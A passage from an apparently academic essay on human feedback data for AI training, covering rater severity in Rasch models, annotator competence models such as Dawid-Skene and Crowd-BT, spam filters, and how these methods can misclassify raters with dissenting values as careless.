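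*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fitted a Rasch model to hate speech labels. The model normally estimates each person's ability to give correct answers, but the researchers assumed there were no correct labels, so they interpreted that estimate as the person's tendency to label content as hateful.

Step 2 allows an essay to have more than one right mark. Ofqual, the English regulator, accepts in *Making a mark…* (2014) that examiners can legitimately disagree, and says that exam boards set tolerances to allow for this. Its *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don’t …yet* (2019) gives the example of an essay on the borderline between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, for which marks of 7 and 8 may be equally correct. Under rules described in its *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017), reviewers can change a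 mark only if they find an error.

When an essay could defensibly get a 7 or an 8, a marker who always gives the 7 may make no error on any single essay. But that marker's candidates will get lower totals than those whose marker always gives the 8. An exam board has a reason to adjust for severity even when every mark is defensible, because candidates' results should not depend on who happens to mark their work.

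Testing bodies also choose cut scores (the scores that separate a pass from a fail, for example) rather than discover them. Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there are no "true" cut scores. A panel of judges recommends a score, and policymakers with the authority to set it make the final decision. They are entitled to make value judgments in doing so, such as lowering the score because they would rather pass a marginal student than fail one.

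Individual examiners can also be severe because of their values. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, the study of the British examination for physicians, mentions a distinction between "candidate centred" examiners, who want to pass as many people as possible, and "patient centred" ones, who want to protect patients from incompetent doctors. Adjusting for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of the 10,145 candidates, with 2.6% passing instead of failing and 1.5% failing instead of passing. The examining body can adjust for severity without knowing why an examiner was severe. A patient-centred examiner may have an admirable motive, but the examining body decides how competent a candidate must be.

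### When there is a written policy

Many feedback tasks do have a standard, however, because the developer has written a policy. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who report their own perceptions of harm, from trained raters, who strictly follow guidelines. The argument fails at step 3 for trained raters. If a trained rater thinks the policy is too permissive and scores by a stricter one, the scores are errors, as they would be if an essay marker disagreed with the rubric and used a different one. The developer should correct the labels but also listen to the rater's objection, because the policy may be a bad one even though the developer has the authority to set it.

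The reply holds only to the extent that the policy determines the correct label. In one dataset that Mishra and colleagues used, five expert raters applied the same guidelines to label each AI-generated image safe or unsafe. On average, 4.09 of the five chose the majority label. If they had chosen labels by coin toss, the average would have been 3.44. The guidelines probably produced much of this agreement, but they left room for mistakes or different readings.

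Raters may also fail to set their own beliefs aside. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports two studies of people labelling sexist tweets and notes that comparing workers' questionnaire answers with their labels gives only limited insight into whether they tried to set those beliefs aside.

What a developer should do about severity therefore depends on the task:

- **The policy settles the case.** Severity relative to the policy is an error, and the developer should correct for it. The correction should move scores towards the policy, which may differ from the panel's average.
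- **The policy leaves room for judgment.** A strict reading and a lenient one may both be legitimate. The developer can still adjust for severity so that responses don't benefit from lenient raters, or can make the policy more precise.
- **The developer wants raters' own opinions.** A rater's bar is part of the answer, and correcting for it discards some of what the developer asked for.

Coyne found that the instructions for many annotation tasks don't make clear which of these applies. When they don't, the developer has to find out what the raters thought they were judging before classifying their severity as a value or an error.

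### Different labels or a different bar

Even when a developer wants raters' own opinions, one rater may consistently score lower than another without holding a different opinion. In the invented example, Ben scores every response one point below Ana. He may agree with her about how good the responses are but reserve a 5 for perfection, or he may think that responses with small faults are not good enough. The developer could distinguish these explanations by asking both raters which responses it should release. Ben would choose the same ones as Ana if he only reads the labels differently, but fewer if he has a stricter standard.

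We can't tell from Ben's scores which explanation is right, because in the Rasch formula, raising all of his thresholds by 1 logit has exactly the same effect as raising his severity by 1 logit. The model can detect centrality, but not whether a shift of all the thresholds comes from how Ben reads the labels or from where he sets the bar.

Labels are often vague enough to cause a shift. Mishra and colleagues report 35 harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, for an AI image made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory": one 0, four 1s, fourteen 2s, ten 3s and six 4s. They describe a 2 as "unsafe" in one place, "slightly unsafe" in another and "moderately harmful" in a third. A rater who gave the image a 2 and one who gave it a 3 may therefore have agreed about how harmful it was.

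A label problem should shrink when the scale has fewer labels or the developer defines them. The Measuring Hate Speech researchers merged some answer options because people were not using all of them as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol report that this left the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide with two options each. If a rater's shift disappears when options are merged, it probably came from how the rater distinguished "agree" from "strongly agree". If it remains, the rater more likely has a different bar, although people can still interpret a word such as "dehumanise" differently.

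Researchers can also test whether groups respond to a set of questions in the same way. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that patterns of answers about hate speech differed with age and personality. It acknowledges that these patterns do not directly show how people's beliefs differ. Different uses of the scale could also produce them.

To show that raters have different standards, researchers need evidence that differences in how raters interpret the labels would not explain. One example is a rater who still makes different decisions about what to release or remove after the developer has explained the labels. Another is a link between ratings and separately measured attitudes. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found such a link between toxicity ratings and beliefs about race, and people who share those beliefs seem unlikely to also share a particular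 interpretation of "very toxic". Researchers can check how raters interpret labels more directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates.

A shift in ratings that appears only on some content is also evidence against a general habit in how a rater uses labels, because a rater who habitually avoids "strongly agree" should avoid it whichever group a comment insults.

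### Ratings of comments about one's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested for shifts of this kind in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus by examining whether people rated comments about their own racial group as more hateful. They called the opposite of severity "sensitivity" and avoided the word "bias" because it implies a correct label, which these comments do not have.

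Sachdeva and colleagues first fitted separate Rasch models to comments about Black people (19,686 annotations) and comments about white people (7,333), holding the difficulty of the questions constant. This gave two severities for each of the 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both kinds of comment. An annotator's lean, as they call it, is the severity on comments about white people minus the severity on comments about Black people. A positive lean means the annotator more readily labels a comment hateful if it targets Black people.

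The median lean was 0.35 logits for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. When a comment targeted Black rather than white people, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for the median Black annotator and 0.97 times as high for the median white annotator. Multiplying the odds by 1.42 would raise a probability of 50% to 59%. Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. For example, liberals leaned more towards comments about Black people than conservatives did.

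These results are fairly good evidence against label reading as the main explanation. Always avoiding the strongest answers raises both of an annotator's severities by about the same amount, so the effect cancels out of the lean. But a lean can reflect knowledge as well as values. A member of the targeted group may recognise an insult that others miss, or recognise that another member is using a slur in a friendly way.

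Two further analyses gave similar results. Sachdeva and colleagues fitted an interaction term for each annotator and target group, and the resulting leans correlated at 0.77 with the original ones. They then used 55,603 annotations of comments about any racial group to estimate an interaction for each pairing of eight annotator groups with eight target groups. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more likely to rate comments about their own group as hateful, but Latinx annotators were not, even though the data included many of their ratings.

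The estimates are much less informative about individuals. Leans varied widely within both groups, and most individual interaction terms were not significantly different from zero. This isn't surprising, because the 4,276 annotators each rated, on average, at most about six of these comments. Classifying someone as a dissenter based on so few ratings would be risky, and using the person's race instead would be worse, because the groups overlap so much.

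Sachdeva and colleagues do not treat every annotator's standard as equally good. They reject sensitivities that favour white supremacy, and recommend interventions to bring majority-group annotators closer to the sensitivities of minority groups, who have relevant experience. That may be right, but it is a judgement about whose standard should prevail, and it can't be derived from severity estimates, which can only show that the groups differ.

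### Do higher scores mean worse violations?

Mishra and colleagues at Google separated how raters use a scale from how they respond to increasingly serious violations. They use "severity" to mean the seriousness of a violation, not the severity of a rater. Their main dataset contains AI-generated images that crowd raters scored for harm from 0 to 4. The raters came from 30 groups, each defined by ethnicity, age and gender, and the researchers used the most common score within a group as the group's score.

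The researchers compared these scores with a reference that labels images safe or unsafe, using two measures that run from 0 to 1:

- **Monotonic precision area (MPA)** is high if the share of unsafe images rises steadily with the score. If 20% of the images that a group scored 1 are unsafe, 40% of its 2s and 70% of its 3s, then its higher scores do indicate worse images. If only 40% of its 3s are unsafe, a 3 from that group means no more than a 2.
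- **Weighted recall area (WRA)** is the chance that an unsafe image gets a higher score than a safe one. Ties count against the raters, so a rater who used all five scores equally often at random would get 0.40.

In a simulation, shifting some of the raters' scores down greatly reduced the WRA but hardly changed the MPA. A severe rater can therefore have a low WRA and still rank images sensibly.

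The real groups did not all follow that pattern. When the experts' guidelines provided the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. On sexual images, for example, Latinx raters had an MPA of 0.34 and white raters 0.45, while their WRAs were 0.62 and 0.64. A constant shift would have lowered WRA and left MPA similar, so severity alone is a poor explanation. These raters may have ranked violations differently from the guidelines, or they may have used the upper scores less consistently. On images showing bias, Black raters did fit the pattern of a constant shift, with the lowest WRA of the five ethnic groups (0.48) and an MPA as high as any other group's (0.21).

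The results also depended on whose judgment served as the reference. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same scores with the rest of the crowd instead of the experts, the Black groups had the lowest MPA and WRA. If Black raters had misunderstood the scale, they should have done badly against the experts as well, so their view of harm more likely differed from the crowd's. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered violations from the perspective of historically marginalised groups better than the crowd did.

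They found similar differences in a second dataset of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups both had a lower MPA than others, measured against the rest of the crowd. Earlier work on these data had found that religious raters gave higher toxicity scores. Their lower MPA means that these scores were also less closely related to what other people found toxic.

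Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that neither their measures nor models such as Rasch's can explain why groups differ, and they recommend qualitative research. They also suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. If the guidelines are the reference, this selects the raters in each group who agree most with the guidelines. That suits a task with a policy, but in a study of people's own opinions it would remove disagreement within groups.

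### What correcting for severity does

Suppose a response has a quality of 0.5 logits, and half the raters in a pool have a severity of −1 while the other half have a severity of 1. If raters can only accept or reject the response, the lenient half accept it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%, and the severe half with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. Correcting for severity by setting it to zero gives 62%, which is the probability for a rater midway between the two groups, but this pool has no such rater.

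In this example, 62% is close to the 60% of the whole pool who would accept the response. The two figures can differ much more when the raters are further apart.

| | Quality 0.5, severities −1 and 1 | Quality 2, severities −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient half accept | 82% | 99% |
| Severe half accept | 38% | 27% |
| Whole pool accept | 60% | 63% |
| Corrected figure | 62% | 88% |

The corrected figure also changes with the panel's average severity, as it did in the summarisation data. If three-quarters of the first pool had a severity of 1 and the rest −1, the figure for the same response would fall from 62% to 50%, even though no rater had changed their mind.

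Correcting for severity is appropriate when comparing responses that different people rated. Suppose only the lenient half rated the response of quality 0.5, and only the severe half rated another of quality 1. The raw acceptance rates are 82% and 50%, so the worse response looks better. The corrected rates are 62% and 73%. Both halves would accept the second response more often than the first, so the corrected ranking is right whether their severity comes from habit or from values. It could be wrong if severity varied with content, as it did for comments about different racial groups.

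The figure of 62% is also appropriate if a severity of zero matches the developer's policy, if there is one. The panel's average may not match it. If anchor items scored under the policy showed that a rater who applied it properly would have a severity of 0.5, the right figure would be 50%.

But if the developer wants to know what share of people would accept the response, the answer is 60%, provided the pool represents those people. A developer deciding whether to release the response to everyone also needs to know that most of the severe half would reject it. Zieky and Perie describe a similar problem with a university's English test for graduate students. The English and mathematics departments may need different levels of fluency, so a single compromise cut score may suit neither.

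A developer can avoid the compromise by keeping severity in its predictions, as Sachdeva and colleagues proposed for the hate speech corpus. The developer would then report 82% for a lenient user and 38% for a severe one, but would still have to decide which standard to apply when both must receive the same response.

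## Why do competence scores and spam filters misread dissenters?

A developer can keep severity in its predictions only if raters scored responses one at a time. Most training data consists of comparisons, where a constant severity cancels out. Ben scores every response one point below Ana, so they choose the same response in every comparison.

Models of comparisons describe raters by competence, a single number for how closely a rater's answers match the ones the model treats as correct. Filters for removing careless raters, whom this literature calls spammers, mostly rely on similar numbers. Researchers developed these methods for questions with a right answer. On other questions, a dissenter and a careless rater can get the same number.

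### An error matrix for each rater

Many competence models derive from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their data came from anaesthetists who used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery. The model assumes that each patient belongs to one true category, which nobody observes (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). Each rater has an error matrix, a table that gives the chance of each rating for each true category. A perfect rater has a 1 in every cell on the diagonal. The matrix can also describe a rater who errs more often on one category than another, such as one who labels 95% of safe responses safe but also labels 30% of unsafe ones safe.

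The usual way to fit the model is to alternate between two calculations. The program starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and compares each rater's labels with them to estimate the error matrices. It then uses the matrices to revise the answers:

P(true category is t) is proportional to πₜ × the product, over raters, of P(the rater's label, if the truth is t)

Here πₜ is the overall frequency of category t. Suppose that safe and unsafe responses are equally common and that three raters are each right 80% of the time. If two label a response safe and the third labels it unsafe, the probability that it is safe is 80%. If the third rater often disagrees with the others and the program lowers that rater's estimated accuracy to 50%, the probability rises to 94%. The third rater's label then counts as 0.94 of an error instead of 0.80, which helps keep that rater's estimated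 accuracy low.

This is reasonable if the third rater is guessing. Pullin and colleagues aim to find each item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined", and a patient's fitness for surgery plausibly has one. But their software will also estimate a true class where one may not exist, such as for whether a teenager should tell strict parents about a relationship. By default, it also assumes that raters are probably right more often than not, using a prior equivalent to about eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct.

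Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the model to language model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, made by 227 annotators, and reduced each judgment of helpfulness to "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. They assume that every comparison has a "latent true preference", though they say they don't mean to force a single correct answer. An annotator's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries in their error matrix. The mean reliability was 0.646.

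That number depends on more than how careful the annotator is. An annotator who never declares a tie has a 0 on the diagonal for ties, so their reliability cannot exceed 0.67 even if all their other choices match the answer key. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with a reliability below 0.4 had judged very few comparisons. Differences between groups may matter too, since *Whose Gold?* found that MultiPref's two pools of annotators sometimes contradict each other even when each pool is unanimous.

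A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each annotation position in the data as one person. The six positions had reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699, but each score may mix several people's work.

The method then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. It also classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote, and dropped them from training. Dropping them is less harmful to the minority than training on a narrow majority's choice, but the language model still learns nothing about what the minority wanted. With the standard training method, the changes raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult queries, from 43.7% to 46.6%, although another model's fell slightly. A win rate averaged over all queries would not show whether the model had become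 worse for people with minority views.

### Competence in comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added competence to the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Their algorithm, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a probability q of agreeing with the true preference:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

Here d is r(A) − r(B), and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the probability in the original model. An annotator with a q of 1 follows the original model. If q is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the annotator's choices have no effect on the rewards. If q is 0, the annotator tends to choose the worse response, and the algorithm treats each choice as evidence that the rejected response is better. Chen and colleagues call such annotators "malicious or poorly informed" and count it as an advantage that the algorithm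 can correct their answers automatically.

The algorithm initially assumes that most annotators are good. If that seems doubtful, Chen and colleagues suggest setting each annotator's initial q from a few pairs with known answers. If no expert can supply the answers, they suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged and at least 90% agree on. A dissenter would fail this test on any pair that only they and a few others see differently. Chen and colleagues also propose considering q when choosing whom to ask next, so an annotator with a q near 0.5 may get less work.

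The Boltzmann-rational model puts competence inside the logistic function instead:

P(rater prefers w to l) = σ(c × (r(w) − r(l)))

The competence c is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who chooses at random and −1 for an adversarial rater who prefers whichever option has the lower reward. If w's reward is 2 logits higher than l's, the ideal rater chooses w 88% of the time, a rater with c = 0.5 73% of the time, and the adversarial rater 12% of the time. Except that it can be negative, c works like the consistency parameter that Uto and Ueno added to the Rasch model.

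The two formulas describe different kinds of error. When the rewards differ by 1 logit, a Crowd-BT annotator with a q of 0.8 chooses the better response 64% of the time, and a Boltzmann-rational rater with a competence of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. When the rewards differ by 5 logits, the Crowd-BT annotator's accuracy rises only to 80%, while the Boltzmann-rational rater's rises to 92%. Crowd-BT therefore suits people whose attention lapses even on easy pairs, and the Boltzmann-rational model suits people who have trouble with small differences.

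Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed an algorithm, BoRaEM, that learns rewards and competences together. It starts every rater at a competence of 0.8, estimates the rewards, uses them to re-estimate the competences, and repeats. It also fixes the scale of the rewards, since doubling them and halving every competence would leave the probabilities unchanged. With the rewards held fixed, the estimate of a rater's competence is:

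c = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of v × d²)

For each comparison, d is now the reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. It is positive when the rater chose the higher-reward response and negative otherwise. The weight v is always positive, so the sum of the differences alone determines whether competence is positive, zero or negative.

### Tests with added spammers

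Shejole and colleagues tested their algorithm on two collections of crowdsourced comparisons. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two photographed people was older, making 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs. In the second, 624 workers compared the difficulty of 472 reading passages. The researchers scored the resulting rankings against the people's real ages and the passages' standard reading levels.

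Modelling competence made little difference to accuracy on the original data. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of the pairs of photographs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. The organisers of FaceAge had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps, so there may have been few bad workers left to find. On the reading passages, BoRaEM scored 69.6%, Bradley–Terry 68.0% and Crowd-BT 70.0%.

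The benefits were much clearer when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave reversed answers. The plain model's rankings became much worse, while those from BoRaEM and similar competence models held up well. But estimating competence takes data, and the plain model did better in simulations with no adversarial workers and few comparisons.

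These are good results for questions about age or reading level. A worker who keeps choosing the younger person when asked who is older has misread the question or is trying to do harm, and reversing their answers improves the ranking. But none of the artificial workers agreed with the rewards on one topic and disagreed on another, as a dissenter might.

### The same score for Cal and Dee

In the invented example, Dee dissents and Cal is careless. We assume most of the panel shares Ana's views and use her scores as the rewards. Each prompt has three responses, which give three possible comparisons. In each comparison, the other raters choose the response they scored higher. The table gives d for each choice.

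| Comparison | Ana and Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 and O2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| O1 and O3 | +3 | tie | +3 |
| O2 and O3 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| C1 and C2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C1 and C3 | +3 | tie | −3 |
| C2 and C3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Cal and Dee both have a sum of 0, so their competence is 0, the score of a rater who chooses at random.

This is a property of the Boltzmann-rational model, so a better algorithm would not avoid it. For fixed rewards, the likelihood of a rater's choices has a single peak, which is at zero whenever the differences sum to zero. Crowd-BT has the same problem and gives a best estimate of 0.5 for both raters. Each rater has one correct choice for every incorrect choice of the same size, so swapping q and 1 − q does not change the likelihood. Agreement with the answer key is also 50% for both raters, excluding Cal's ties.

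More data of the same kind would not help Dee. If Dee judged a thousand prompts, half of them contested, and kept following the same principle, the sum would stay at 0 and the program would assign a higher probability to Dee choosing at random.

Estimated competence is exactly zero only when half of the comparisons are contested, but a dissenter can be mistaken for a careless rater at other proportions too. Suppose the rewards in every pair differ by 2 logits, and a dissenter always opposes the rewards on contested pairs and follows them on the rest. If a quarter of the pairs are contested, the dissenter agrees with the rewards 75% of the time, and the estimated competence is ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 2, or 0.55. A careless rater who reads half of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest would also agree about 75% of the time and get 0.55. If three-quarters of the pairs are contested, the dissenter's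 estimated competence is −0.55, and the algorithm treats each of their choices as evidence for the response they rejected.

Summing across the two prompts discards the information that separates Cal from Dee. Dee's differences add up to 6 on the coffee stain and −6 on the teenager, while Cal's add up to −1 and 1, so both raters total 0. Correlations with Ana's scores show the same pattern. Across all six responses, the correlation is 0 for both raters, but on the coffee stain and the teenager separately, it is 1 and −1 for Dee and −0.19 and 0.19 for Cal.

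Two prompts are too few to rule out random ranking. Someone who ranked three responses at random would match or exactly reverse Ana's order a third of the time, and would do one or the other on both prompts one time in nine. If the pattern continued over dozens of prompts, it would be much less likely to be chance, but a single competence score would still be zero.

### What happens to a rater with low competence

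A rater with a competence of 0 has no influence on the rewards that BoRaEM learns. With that score, Dee would lose influence not only on the question about the teenager but also on the one about coffee stains, where Dee agrees with everyone. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes similar models, which estimate a precision for each annotator, treat comparisons from annotators with very low precision as nearly random, and give them less weight.

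*RE-PO* (2025) presents a training method that weights each label by how likely it is to be correct, estimated partly from the language model's own predictions. The weight approaches 1 when the model gives the chosen response a high probability, and approaches 0 when the label is judged to be noise. If the model was trained mostly on the majority's choices, the method would therefore tend to give less weight to labels that contradict the majority. *RE-PO* acknowledges that if the model is badly misaligned at the start, the method may place high confidence in incorrect labels.

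Competence, like misfit in the Rasch model, depends on who is on the panel. If most raters shared Dee's views, Ana would have a competence of zero instead of Dee.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the majority matters. It uses the same logistic formula to train simulated robots from comparisons of behaviour, and calls the competence parameter trust. The paper notes that the method estimates each expert's trust by comparing their preferences with the reward it has learned so far. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, the paper's preferred version found the right reward in all 200 runs, giving the reliable experts an average trust of about 0.84 and the adversary about −0.84. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it never found the right reward. It learned the reverse and distrusted the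 reliable expert.

They also simulated an expert who reversed each preference with a probability of 25% or 50%. That expert's trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored their feedback. The method would treat Dee similarly, even though Dee's reversals follow a principle rather than being random. Hosseini and colleagues say that a single trust value cannot represent an expert whose reliability depends on the context, and they leave this problem for future work.

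A rater who reverses every choice is more informative than one who reverses only some. In another of their tests, replacing a random expert with an adversarial one improved the robot's performance in three of four matched comparisons when feedback was scarce, because the method could turn the adversary's choices around. Turning choices around makes sense for a robot learning to walk, since the researchers had defined what counts as walking well. But if the method does the same to a person who rejects most of the majority's values, the developer trains the language model towards the responses that person rejected, which misrepresents them more than ignoring them would.

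A model can also fit a rater's pattern well and still misread it. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) observes that Crowd-BT cannot detect a worker with a systematic bias, such as a preference for items on the left of the screen, and treats that worker as random. Its alternative, FactorBT, assumes that a worker sometimes follows the rewards and sometimes follows irrelevant features, which the analyst lists in advance. If the analyst listed "urges honesty with parents" as a feature, the model could probably distinguish Dee from Cal. But it would also treat Dee's principle like a habit of clicking on the left, and try to remove its influence from the rewards. The analyst decides which features are irrelevant, and fitting the model can't check that decision.

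### How spam filters score raters

Many projects remove some raters instead of giving them less weight. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for choosing whom to remove, all based only on the raters' labels.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that an annotator either gives the true label or spams. If m is the annotator's competence and gₖ is the chance that they pick label k when spamming:

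P(label k) = m + (1 − m) × gₖ if k is the true label, and (1 − m) × gₖ if it is not

For example, an annotator with a competence of 0.7 who clicks "safe" 80% of the time when spamming would label an unsafe response unsafe with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. The formula doesn't allow for an annotator who reads a response carefully and gives an answer other than the true one. Suppose the answer key marks half of the responses safe, and a dissenter agrees with the key on half of the safe responses and half of the unsafe ones. MACE's best estimate of the dissenter's competence is then 0, with a 50% chance of clicking each label when spamming, just as for someone who tosses a coin.

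CrowdTruth is a set of measures that allows for ambiguity. A worker's quality is the product of two scores, one for similarity to other workers and one for agreement with the combined label on each item. Both scores count disagreement less on items where many people disagree, which should help a dissenter who belongs to a large minority. But if 19 of 20 people agree on an item, the measures treat the item as clear and lower the dissenter's quality score more.

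Researchers can also calculate each annotator's average agreement with every other annotator, as Fleisig and colleagues did using Cohen's kappa. Someone who clicks "safe" on every item has a kappa of 0 with any annotator who uses more than one label, because the two agree exactly as often as chance would predict. A dissenter who disagrees with most people more often than chance would predict has a negative kappa, so a filter that removes the lowest scores would remove the dissenter before the person who always clicks "safe".

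### What the filters removed

To test the filters, Fleisig and colleagues used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. The first was DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of conversations with AI. In it, 123 annotators each labelled the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and 19 of the annotators (15%) were marked as spammers. The second was a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, about their experiences of the work. All 207 respondents answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 respondents (19%) were marked as spammers.

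Each filter removed the annotators with the lowest scores. Removing nobody would correctly classify 104 of the 123 DICES-350 annotators (85%) and 81% of the survey respondents, because they are not spammers. A filter improves on that only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

None of the filters managed this on the survey. However many people they removed, at least half were genuine respondents. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat the baseline when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline. Even the best result was modest, because removing 4% of 123 annotators takes out about five people and leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

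Fleisig and colleagues also measured whether filtering distorted the opinions of genuine annotators. For each item, they compared the average label after filtering with the average among everyone not marked as a spammer. On the survey, the difference between the two averages changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of respondents, and then grew. On DICES-350, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of the labels, and CrowdTruth reduced it most.

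A filter can make the data less representative than no filter at all. Suppose 100 people judge a response. Ten click "safe" without reading it, and of the 90 who read it, 70 say it is safe and 20 say it is unsafe. So 22% of the people who read it consider it unsafe, and without a filter, 20% of all the answers are "unsafe". If a filter removes the ten people who agree least with the others, it removes ten of the 20 who said "unsafe", and the share of "unsafe" answers falls to 11%.

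### Spammers who give fixed answers

The filters did badly partly because most spammers in these two datasets had scores and answer variety within the normal range for genuine annotators. The minority who stood out, most clearly on DICES-350, gave less varied answers than other people. They seem to have mostly repeated one answer.

Methods based on agreement work better against people who answer at random. To confirm this, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with artificial ones. When these answered at random, all three filters beat the baseline on both datasets. When they always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both. MACE identified all of them on DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so people who always chose it matched MACE's estimated answer key and appeared highly competent.

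In Uto and Ueno's experiment with essay raters, the three raters they told to hurry also appeared more consistent than most of the others. A filter that assumes careless people are erratic can miss those who save time by repeating an answer. It may instead remove people whose answers vary because they respond to the content in an unusual way.

The labels that marked people as spammers were inferred and could be mistaken, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. The datasets' creators reportedly based them on manual checks, attention checks, records such as timing, and the pattern of each person's answers. Because the answers were part of the evidence, people who gave fixed answers may have been easier to mark as spammers. Some labeled spammers whose answers resembled everyone else's may have been genuine annotators who failed an attention check. If so, the filters were somewhat better than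 the results suggest.

No one marked which of the remaining annotators were principled dissenters, either. The study shows that filtering removed genuine annotators and changed the distribution of opinion, but not how many of those removed held a stable and considered view. Some were probably attentive people who made more mistakes than others.

These findings will be hard to check on other data. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. Many of the rest had no record of who the spammers were. In others, the spammers' answers had been lost or only one person had been removed. The Measuring Hate Speech researchers described how they excluded workers, but the excluded workers' ratings are not available, so nobody outside the project can check how many were dissenters. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have no record of spammers either, so researchers cannot use one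 to find out whether the annotators whom Huang and colleagues scored as unreliable were careless or merely disagreed with the rest.

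## What must be assumed to tell carelessness from different values?

Filters and competence models would make fewer mistakes if each person rated more responses, but no amount of data would eliminate every mistake. A careless rater and a rater with different values can have exactly the same probability of giving each rating. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the general problem that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. To choose between carelessness and different values, an analyst has to assume something that the ratings cannot confirm.

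### Level, scale and sign

In the many-facet Rasch model, the chance of each score depends on θ − β − α − τₖ, which is quality minus difficulty, severity and threshold. Adding any constant m to every quality and every severity gives

(θ + m) − β − (α + m) − τₖ = θ − β − α − τₖ

Adding m logits to every response's quality and to every rater's severity changes no probability. Severity is therefore meaningful only relative to the pool of raters, whose average may itself be too strict or too lenient.

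In the competence models, a rater's choice depends on c × (r(w) − r(l)), the rater's competence times the difference in reward between the two responses. Shejole and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every competence by the same constant leaves this product unchanged. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time. This result fits a competence of 1 if A is 1 logit better than B, or a competence of 0.25 if A is 4 logits better. Comparisons can therefore show that one rater is twice as competent as another, but not whether the pool as a whole is careful.

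Perfect raters would not solve this, because they would always choose the better response, whether it was slightly or much better. Their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) avoids the problem by assuming that the developer already knows each rater's competence.

The constant can also be −1, which reverses the sign of every reward and every competence. Nine raters with a competence of 0.8 and one with −0.8 then become nine adversaries and one reliable rater, and the better responses become the worse ones. Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the rewards only up to a shift and a rescaling, and the raters' trust values only up to a matching rescaling. That rescaling can be negative, which reverses the sign of every trust value. Their method's starting point determines which of the two signs it finds.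 The Dawid–Skene model has a similar symmetry. If we swap "safe" and "unsafe" in the hidden true labels, and swap the rows of every rater's error matrix to match, the probability of every label the raters gave stays the same.

Analysts break the tie by assuming that the majority is competent, which on a contested question makes the majority's opinion the answer key.

### A severe pool, an indifferent rater and someone who finds nothing unsafe

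Suppose a developer releases a new model, hires new raters, and gets lower scores than last year. The responses may be worse, or the new raters may all be stricter. The ratings show how the new raters differ from one another, but not whether the whole group is stricter than last year's. Hiring more people from the same source would not help, because they would probably be just as strict.

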